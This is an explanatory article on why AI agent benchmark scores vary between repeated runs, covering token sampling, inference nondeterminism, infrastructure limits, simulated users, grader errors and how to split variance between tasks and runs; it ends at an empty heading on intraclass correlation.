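# Variance and grading noise when AI agents are run repeatedly on the same tasks

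## Agents, tasks, graders and repeated runs

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and browsing web pages, and use each result to choose the next step. Researchers compare agents by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the share of tasks that each agent completes. An agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so its score can change even when the agent has not. The grader, which marks the agent's work, can also make mistakes, sometimes inconsistently and sometimes in the same way every time. These effects limit what a single published score can show about an agent and make it harder to establish that one agent is better than another.

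### The parts of an evaluation

The model produces text, and a program around it called the scaffold (many sources say "harness") does the rest. The scaffold supplies the instructions, tools and memory, runs the commands that the model writes, and returns the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presents a scaffold for programming work. At each step the model writes a short thought and one command, the scaffold runs the command, and the model sees the output before the next step. Its file viewer displays at most 100 lines at a time, and its editor discards edits that contain syntax errors.

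GPT-4's score on one set of 300 programming tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and "agent" here always means the pair. To compare models on equal terms, the SWE-bench maintainers run them all in one minimal scaffold with a simple loop and a command line.

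A task consists of an instruction and a condition for success. The agent carries out the task in an environment, which is the computer system it can read and change, including files, installed software and perhaps a website or database. The grader turns the finished run into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people. Code graders are cheap to run and give reproducible results, but can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model graders handle open-ended work better, but may score the same work differently when they grade it again.

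### One repair task, from instruction to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests that the developers of 12 popular Python projects had already resolved. OpenAI later had software developers screen the tasks and released a subset of 500, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of programming agents. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in 2026 because some tests rejected correct work and models had seen some of the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). The form of the tasks is still a good guide to how agent evaluations work.

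One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had found that the function `kernS`, which turns typed text into a formula, crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error message about a variable named `kern` being used before it had a value. The agent receives that bug report as its only instruction, along with a copy of SymPy from before the repair. It never sees the tests that determine whether it passes.

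Finding the fault is a large part of the work, because the average project in the original benchmark had about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the developers' fix edited about 33 lines. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes a pipeline for collecting similar tasks, includes the record of one agent that was told to reproduce the error with a script, edit the source code, and run the script again. On the SymPy task, an agent following that routine would trigger the crash, search for `kernS`, read and change the code around it, and check that the crash was gone. The result is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

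The grader applies the patch to a copy of the old code, adds the developers' tests and runs two groups of them. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. For SymPy, the test shown checks that `kernS` returns the formula 2x/(x−1) when given the text from the bug report. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and they check whether the patch breaks other parts of the program. The patch must pass every test in both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial repair, or a repair that breaks something else, therefore counts as a failure just as a missing patch does.

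Grading an agent is much harder than grading a single answer to a question, where the grader compares one response with a key. An agent takes many steps, each of which depends on what the environment returned before, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. Agent tasks also seldom have just one right answer. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported a bug in the web framework Django and proposed changing both ends of a text pattern. The developers changed only one end, having confirmed that the other already behaved correctly. Either patch fixes the bug, so a comparison with the developers' text would reject a good repair, whereas a test of behaviour can accept both. The grader also often has to check more than the agent's own account of its work. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but success depends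 on whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Ten runs of five tasks

A run, also called a "trial" or "attempt", is one independent try by an agent at one task. A benchmark run is one run on every task in a benchmark. The trajectory is the full record of a run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines it as the opening prompt followed by the model's outputs and the environment's responses, in the order they occurred.

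The task success rate is the probability that a given agent, in a given set-up, passes a given task in one run. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it by running the agent on the task repeatedly and taking the share of runs that passed.

The following table uses invented results for one agent, five tasks and ten benchmark runs (P = pass, F = fail).

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Share passed |
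|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | 100% |
| B | P | P | P | F | P | P | P | P | F | P | 80% |
| C | P | F | P | P | F | F | P | F | F | P | 50% |
| D | F | F | P | F | F | F | F | P | F | F | 20% |
| E | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | 0% |
| Score of the run | 60% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |

Each column shows the score an evaluator would have reported after running the benchmark once. Run 3 gives 80% and run 9 gives 20%. If the evaluator had got run 9's score, changed the instructions, and then got run 3's score, the change might have seemed to produce a gain of 60 percentage points, even though the agent is the same in both runs by construction.

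The mean of the ten scores is 50%. The variance measures how far the scores lie from the mean. Eight of them are 10 points away and two are 30 points away, so the squared distances add up to 8 × 100 + 2 × 900 = 2,600. Dividing by nine gives a variance of about 289. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because the mean comes from the same ten scores. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 17 points, and describes how far a single benchmark run typically falls from the mean.

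The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here that is 17 / √10, or about 5.4 points. Another ten runs on the same five tasks would probably give a mean within several points of 50%. A different set of five tasks could give a quite different mean, and the standard error does not include that uncertainty. The swings in the table are unusually large because there are only five tasks. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the chance results of individual tasks partly cancel, and the score usually varies by a few points between runs.

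The mean doesn't show which tasks have unstable results. A second agent might always pass A and B, pass C half the time, and never pass D or E. Its mean would also be 50%, but its results would vary on one task instead of three, and a single run could only score 40% or 60%. Yang and colleagues noticed something similar in real results in 2024. Over six runs, their agent's average changed little, while its results on individual tasks changed considerably. Two other measures, pass@k (at least one of k runs passes) and pass^k (all k runs pass), show differences that the mean does not.

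Within-task variance is variation among runs of the same agent on the same task. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the task success rate. Using the observed pass rates as p, the variance is 0.25 for task C, 0.16 for B and D, and zero for A and E. Between-task variance is the variation in success rates across tasks, which here range from 0% to 100%.

Even the stable rows leave the agent's true success rate uncertain. An agent with a 10% chance of passing task E would still fail all ten runs about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Ten failures make a high success rate very unlikely, but they don't show that the agent can't pass the task.

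### What a changed score can reflect

When a score changes between two benchmark runs, the agent may have acted differently, for example by searching for a different word, reading a different file, and then writing a different fix. This can happen even with the same instructions on the same machine, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

The conditions may also have differed. When engineers at Anthropic gave an agent five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten runs each, its score rose by 1.54 points. The research group Epoch AI identified faults in the online services that evaluators use to reach a model as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models. A run that ends because a service stopped responding looks the same as any other failure in a table of passes and fails.

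The remaining possibility is that the grader judged differently. Grader noise is variation in the verdict when the same finished work is graded again. An evaluator can isolate it by repeating only the grading, since repeating the whole run would mix changes in the grading with changes in the work. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, did this with a set of fixed submissions.

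Errors from any source can be random or systematic. A random error sometimes raises the score and sometimes lowers it, so averaging over more runs reduces it. With forty runs instead of ten, the standard error in the invented example would fall from 5.4 points to 2.7. A systematic error, such as a memory limit that is always too tight for one task, shifts the score in the same direction every time, so averaging does not reduce it.

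A faulty test can also give the same wrong result on every run. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. OpenAI found that the task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the instruction. An agent that writes a working solution but gives the function another name will fail every time. This is a false fail, meaning correct work marked wrong, and ten such runs would look the same as row E. Row A could likewise consist of false passes, because a test too weak to detect wrong work will pass it just as consistently. Consistent results therefore don't prove that the grading is sound, and someone has to examine the tasks and the work itself.

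### What benchmark papers disclose

Evaluators have commonly run each task once. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard practice in research papers, model releases and public rankings, and add that authors too rarely report how many runs a score is based on. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it said in a footnote that it had compared scaffolds using a single run of each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, had already found by 2018 that variation between runs made reported improvements hard to interpret.

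In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how much a reader can learn about the runs behind published results. They had found two reports with SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell which to cite. They audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks that grade single answers or short pieces of code. For each of five kinds of information, they gave a paper 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

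| Information | Agent benchmarks (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings and number of runs | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score of the papers | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, time or money its runs used. None identified the exact software image in which the agents worked, so a later evaluator cannot be sure of recreating the same conditions. Only the WebArena and AgentBench papers received full marks for model settings and number of runs.

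The scores are rough because they come from one auditor's single pass through twelve papers, and some of the decisions are hard to reconcile. The SWE-bench paper stated its sampling method and its single attempt per task but received half marks, partly because it did not name the software that ran its open model. AgentBench omitted the same detail and received full marks, after a disagreement that Moghadasi and Ghaderi report. The empty cost column and the missing software images do not depend on such close judgments. The auditor found omissions but no false statements, and a low score does not mean that the experiments were careless.

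Some later benchmarks report more. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, ran every task three times, averaged the results within each task, and published 95% confidence intervals. Expense still limits repetition. For example, the November 2026 results in *Accelerate Bench* use each agent's first run, and only two agents were run three times.

A published interval may also leave out variation between runs altogether. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extract facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, calculates its intervals by resampling the genes while keeping the runs fixed. The intervals show how much the score depends on the choice of genes but, as the paper warns, not how much it would change if the agents ran again.

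## Why identical runs end differently

Even with the same model, scaffold, instructions and task, runs can differ because the model generates different text or because the websites, services and machines the agent depends on behave differently.

### Random choice of tokens

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calls this draw the clearest source of randomness within text generation.

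A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen. At 0.5 it has an 88% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At "temperature 0" the software skips the random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token.

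An evaluator can keep the randomness but make it repeatable by setting a seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same token. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or control how a hosted service computes the probabilities.

### Numerical differences at temperature 0

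A model's output usually isn't repeatable even at temperature 0, although in principle it should be. This is because computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gives exactly the same result each time. Horace He used this result in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, to show that the unpredictable order in which a processor's parallel parts may finish their work is not the main cause of differences between identical runs. Many engineers had blamed that order.

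The order of addition changes mainly because servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides the sums differently depending on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the processor may split the work between two units and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, both units are already busy, so one unit adds the four numbers in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the evaluator can't see or control.

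A difference this small changes the output only when two tokens have almost the same score, but a long text contains many near-ties. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

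The company then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The developers of the serving program SGLang reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and added seeds that also make runs above temperature 0 repeatable. They still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. On shared servers, one request that needs repeatable output forces the whole batch through the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56% in a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026).

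Zhao and colleagues found a faster method in August 2026. Their system processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch to a fixed size while generating the answer, so that the standard fast routines always divide the sums in the same way. It handled 15% to 324% more work than servers using the fixed-order routines, and its outputs were identical in their tests. The guarantee applies only if the hardware, software and model weights stay the same, which a customer of a hosted model can't ensure. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, for instance, fixed the version of each agent and the name of each model, but the service controlled which build of the model answered.

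### Ten benchmark runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such differences change the scores of programming agents. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and tested every pair at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of the twelve set-ups ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

One scaffold, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal program. The other, R2E-Gym, had more features, and one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, had been trained in it. Two of the models ran on processors the researchers controlled, and Devstral-2 ran on its developer's hosted service. A fault in one scaffold or service is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The table gives the mean score of the ten benchmark runs and their standard deviation in percentage points.

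| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

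The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores repeatable. The standard deviation did not fall for any of the six pairs, and it rose for four. That rise isn't good evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because a standard deviation based on ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The setting also changed what the researchers were testing, since DeepSWE-preview's score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2's stayed about the same.

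Results on individual tasks change more between runs than the total score does. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, a simulated user comments only after a first attempt has failed, so first attempts with and without that user are repeats of the same experiment. At temperature 0, one model's pass-or-fail result differed between two such repeats on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and another model's differed on 104 of 820 (12.7%).

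### How one token changes the rest of a run

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model has a different input in each run, so its probabilities for later tokens also differ. In an ordinary chat, this may change only the wording, but in an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a different word can lead to a different command, which returns different information for the next decision.

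Two long runs will almost certainly differ somewhere. Suppose two runs that have matched so far always have a 99.9% chance of choosing the same next token. They would have about a 37% chance of matching for 1,000 tokens and less than a 1% chance for 5,000.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the median first difference came at the fifth token after the shared instructions, and for Qwen3-32B it came at the ninth. At temperature 0, runs diverged later, at token 56 for DeepSWE-preview and token 32 for Qwen3-32B, but still within the first 1% of the run.

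They traced one pair of runs in detail. The task, from Django, was to change the `Paginator` class, which divides a long list into pages, so that a programmer could loop over the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and the runs went as follows:

1. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical, including its plan to find where the class was defined.
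2. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".
3. The first run then searched inside a single file, `django/core/paginator.py`, whose location it had assumed. The second searched the whole `django/core/` folder.
4. The first run had the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax of the code, and it failed. The second read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

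In this case, a small difference in wording came before a different search and a different repair. That doesn't prove the wording decided the result, because every later token could also have differed. To measure the effect of token 94, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

Vague instructions increase the effect of these differences, because an agent may choose one reasonable interpretation in one run and another in the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. When they rewrote the instructions to state the conditions for success explicitly, the share of tasks that an agent using GPT-5 passed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They drew on the grading programs to write the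 new instructions, so the gain partly reflects better knowledge of what the grader would accept.

### Measurements on stronger models

All three models in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues were open-weight and much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Later measurements on stronger models show a similar spread in the total score, but the number of unstable tasks varies widely.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) ran seven recent models five times each on 100 large programming tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work. Run-to-run variation gave the five-run means 95% intervals of between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single benchmark run, close to the earlier range of 0.7 to 1.8. The comparison is loose because having fewer tasks normally increases the variation and partial credit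 normally reduces it.

Scores on single tasks varied much more. The average standard deviation within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable 5.1 had the most stable total of the seven models, because its gains on some tasks cancelled its losses on others. Some of that stability was probably luck, since with that much variation within tasks, the total would typically vary by about 1.7 points across independent runs, and Fable 5.1's varied by about 0.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues replaced runs that failed for infrastructure reasons or reached the limit on steps or output, so their figures leave out some of the variation an ordinary user would see.

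Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern in *PLE* (2026), a test of physical engineering. Three runs in the Claude Code scaffold scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. The standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points across scaffolds, but results on single tasks varied substantially.

An agent's results vary little between runs if it nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 OSWorld tasks five times each. It received full credit in every run for 42 tasks and in no run for six, and only the remaining two changed between full and incomplete credit. A stronger model is thus more repeatable on an easy benchmark, but its results can vary again on harder tasks.

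Scores on a single difficult task can vary so much between runs that they hide the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, six pairings of agent and model each ran 52 times on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the averages of the six pairings. When the researchers retrained finished programs and scored them again, the results matched to within about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from what the agents had done.

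### Tools, networks and machines

Making the model's output repeatable doesn't make the whole run repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller open models on OSWorld at temperature 0, using routines whose output did not depend on batch size. Results still varied between runs. UI-TARS-1.5 passed 29.0% of tasks on average but only 20.5% in all three runs, and the other two models showed similar gaps. If the routines worked as intended, the differences must have come from what the agents saw, such as a window that had not finished loading when the scaffold took a screenshot. Giving the agents a fixed plan to follow in every run did not consistently help.

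After cosmetic changes to the desktop that had no bearing on the tasks, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Agents that use the live internet face larger changes between runs. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists web pages that change, online services that respond differently and data left over from earlier sessions. Services can also fail to respond. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) imitated such failures by rejecting 10% of an agent's tool calls at random. Scores fell noticeably at every level of difficulty, and fell further at a 30% rejection rate. At a 10% failure rate, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 88% chance of meeting at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

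The machine can influence an agent's choices. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (Mastykarz, 2026) describes giving four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. In another test, of which cloud provider agents would choose by default, the agent picked Microsoft's Azure. The test account was named `azureuser`, and the name appeared in every file path the agent saw, so the evaluators couldn't tell whether it had affected the choice.

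Software around the agent can also help it without appearing in the record of the set-up. On a programmer's own machine, an editor may report errors in the agent's code as it writes, whereas a bare test container may not. Automatic updates can also change the scaffold's hidden instructions from one day to the next. Microsoft gives no scores for these effects, so their size is unknown. Because they apply equally to every run on the same machine, ten runs there could agree closely and still differ from ten runs on another machine.

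### Simulated users

Some benchmarks test an agent in conversation, for example as a customer-service assistant that must follow company rules. A second language model usually plays the customer. That model's replies vary from run to run, as the agent's do, and using a different model as the customer can change the agent's overall score.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across all tasks, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the retail tasks alone. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer model, so part of the difference is ordinary variation between runs, but chance alone would rarely produce a 15-point gap over so many tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-4o as the agent, in which replacing Claude Sonnet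 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer changed the success rate by nearly 9 points.

The simulated customers often broke their instructions, most commonly by giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened a conversation with a name and telephone number, although the agent was supposed to ask for them. This fault changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so the test was easier. Customers abandoned their goal much less often, but this lowered the pass rate by about 52 points. A language model judged these faults, and Jain and Sandhu checked only a small sample by hand.

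### Memory limits

The most detailed evidence on machine limits comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). The company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and found that their scores did not match the official ranking. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of errors in the computing system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

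Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Terminal-Bench recommends an allowance for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The service behind the official ranking let containers exceed it briefly.

The engineers then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended allowance to no limit. The rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the allowance and 0.5% without a limit. Success rates showed no statistically significant change up to three times the allowance (p = 0.40), but with no limit the success rate was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

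In the first stretch, the extra memory mostly prevented accidental shutdowns. Most of the runs that had shut down this way were already heading for failure, so the score hardly changed. Preventing the shutdowns made the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier. Scores differed by just under 2 points across this range, which is too little for the experiment to distinguish from chance but doesn't show that the effect was zero.

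Above three times the allowance, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can't explain the whole gain. The higher limit also let agents complete tasks with methods that need a lot of memory. On one task that requires fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore tests whether an agent can find a method that uses little memory, while a generous limit also credits agents that succeed with heavier tools. Both are reasonable to measure, but the two scores are not interchangeable.

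The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but Anthropic did not test other companies' models rigorously. It recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allowance and a separate, higher maximum for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than the noise. It also advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points on public rankings until evaluators document and match their set-ups.

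### Time of day

Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy. They did not measure the effect.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found that a model's scores varied with the time of day and the day of the week, although they tested an older model on a single question instead of an agent task. They gave GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months and averaged each group of ten scores. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 20% of the variance in these averages, and the combined pattern rose and fell by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that make answers worse, but they had no access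 to the servers to check.

The evidence for a daily rhythm is still weak. Individual answers varied so much that chance alone would give averages of ten answers a standard deviation of about 0.08, and results from one physics problem may not apply to other work. If the effect exists in agents, it would shift ten benchmark runs from the same evening in a similar way, and their close agreement would make the score look more certain than it is. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several times and days for this reason.

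## Separating differences between tasks from differences between runs

Running an agent on a benchmark ten times shows how much its score varies, but not how far to trust the average. Trust in the average depends on how much of the variation comes from differences in task difficulty and how much comes from runs that end differently on the same task, because extra runs average out only the variation between runs.

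### Splitting the variance of passes and fails

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Let pᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i, and μ the average of pᵢ over all tasks. If an evaluator picks a task at random and runs the agent once, the agent passes with probability μ, so the variance of the result is μ(1 − μ).

Let B stand for the between-task variance and W for the average within-task variance, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the mean of pᵢ² is B + μ². It follows that

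W = (mean of pᵢ) − (mean of pᵢ²) = μ − μ² − B,

and therefore

μ(1 − μ) = B + W.

For the five invented tasks in the first table, the mean is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. If we treat the observed shares as the true rates, the variance within tasks is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is (0 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0) / 5 = 0.114. The remaining 0.136 is between tasks. The second agent in that example, whose results varied on only one task, has the same mean and total variance, but only 0.05 of its variance is within tasks.

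*New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each set. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions than across the logic questions.

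### Two standard errors

The score of one benchmark run is the average of N results, one per task. If chance affects each task independently, the variance of that score is W/N. B does not enter, because every run uses the same tasks. Averaging m benchmark runs divides the variance by m, so the standard error of the mean is

√(W / Nm)

for a claim about these N tasks only.

Evaluators often want to claim more than that. A company choosing a programming agent cares about its own bugs, not the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks stand for a larger population, the mean also depends on which tasks happened to enter the benchmark, and the standard error becomes

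√(B / N + W / Nm).

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) derive this formula in *Beyond the Singular* and point out that more runs shrink the within-task term towards zero but don't change the between-task term, which only more tasks can reduce.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the included questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

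The formula for similar tasks assumes that the benchmark's tasks are independent draws from the population. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when tasks share a source. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench come from only 12 projects, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty about how an agent would do on tasks from another project.

Evaluators don't know the true rates, so they estimate W from the observed shares. This estimate is slightly too small on average, and multiplying it by m/(m − 1) corrects the bias. For the five invented tasks, it rises from 0.114 to 0.127. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-driven scientific research, uses a version of this estimate that also works for partial credit and unequal numbers of runs. It computes the variance of the run scores on each task, divides by that task's number of runs, adds the results, takes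 the square root and divides by N. One agent scored 0.505 with a standard error of 0.006, which covers variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

W also includes grader noise if the evaluator grades each run only once.

### An agent that passes 34.4% of 500 tasks

In the ten-run study of programming agents by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between benchmark runs.

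If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, the total variance would be 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.226, all of it within tasks. The standard deviation of the score between runs would then be √(0.226 / 500), or 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.113, so about half of the total variance lies between tasks.

The standard error of the mean, in percentage points, is then as follows.

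| Benchmark runs | Claim about these 500 tasks | Claim about similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Ten runs cut the uncertainty about these tasks by two thirds, but the uncertainty about similar tasks by only a quarter, and more runs would never bring the latter below 1.5 points. The usual error bar for a single benchmark run, √(μ(1 − μ) / N), gives the 2.1 in the last column, so it is valid for similar tasks but too wide for these tasks.

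Computing the standard error as √(0.226 / 5,000), or 0.7 points, wrongly treats all 5,000 results as independent. That figure is too large for the average score on these 500 tasks and less than half the correct standard error for the average score on similar tasks in general.

Ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, so the split for this one agent is rough, but the study's other set-ups support it. All twelve standard deviations are smaller than we would expect if every task had the same success rate, and that would be very unlikely if the tasks were equally hard. The estimated within-task share ranges from 18% to 94% of the total and averages 49%.

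On small benchmarks, the choice of tasks can affect an agent's score far more than differences between runs. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani et al., 2026) tests agents on engineering problems such as designing an optical chip that separates light by wavelength. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the benchmark three times. Its score on the 16 open-ended tasks had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across runs, which gives a 95% range of roughly ±4 points for a single run. Resampling the tasks gave an interval of ±12 points.

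An evaluator with a fixed budget who wants to generalize to similar tasks should normally cover more tasks before repeating any. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of 10. Once the evaluator has used every available task, any further runs must be repeats. The calculation is different for a comparison of two agents, because running both on the same tasks cancels part of the between-task uncertainty.

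### The intraclass correlation

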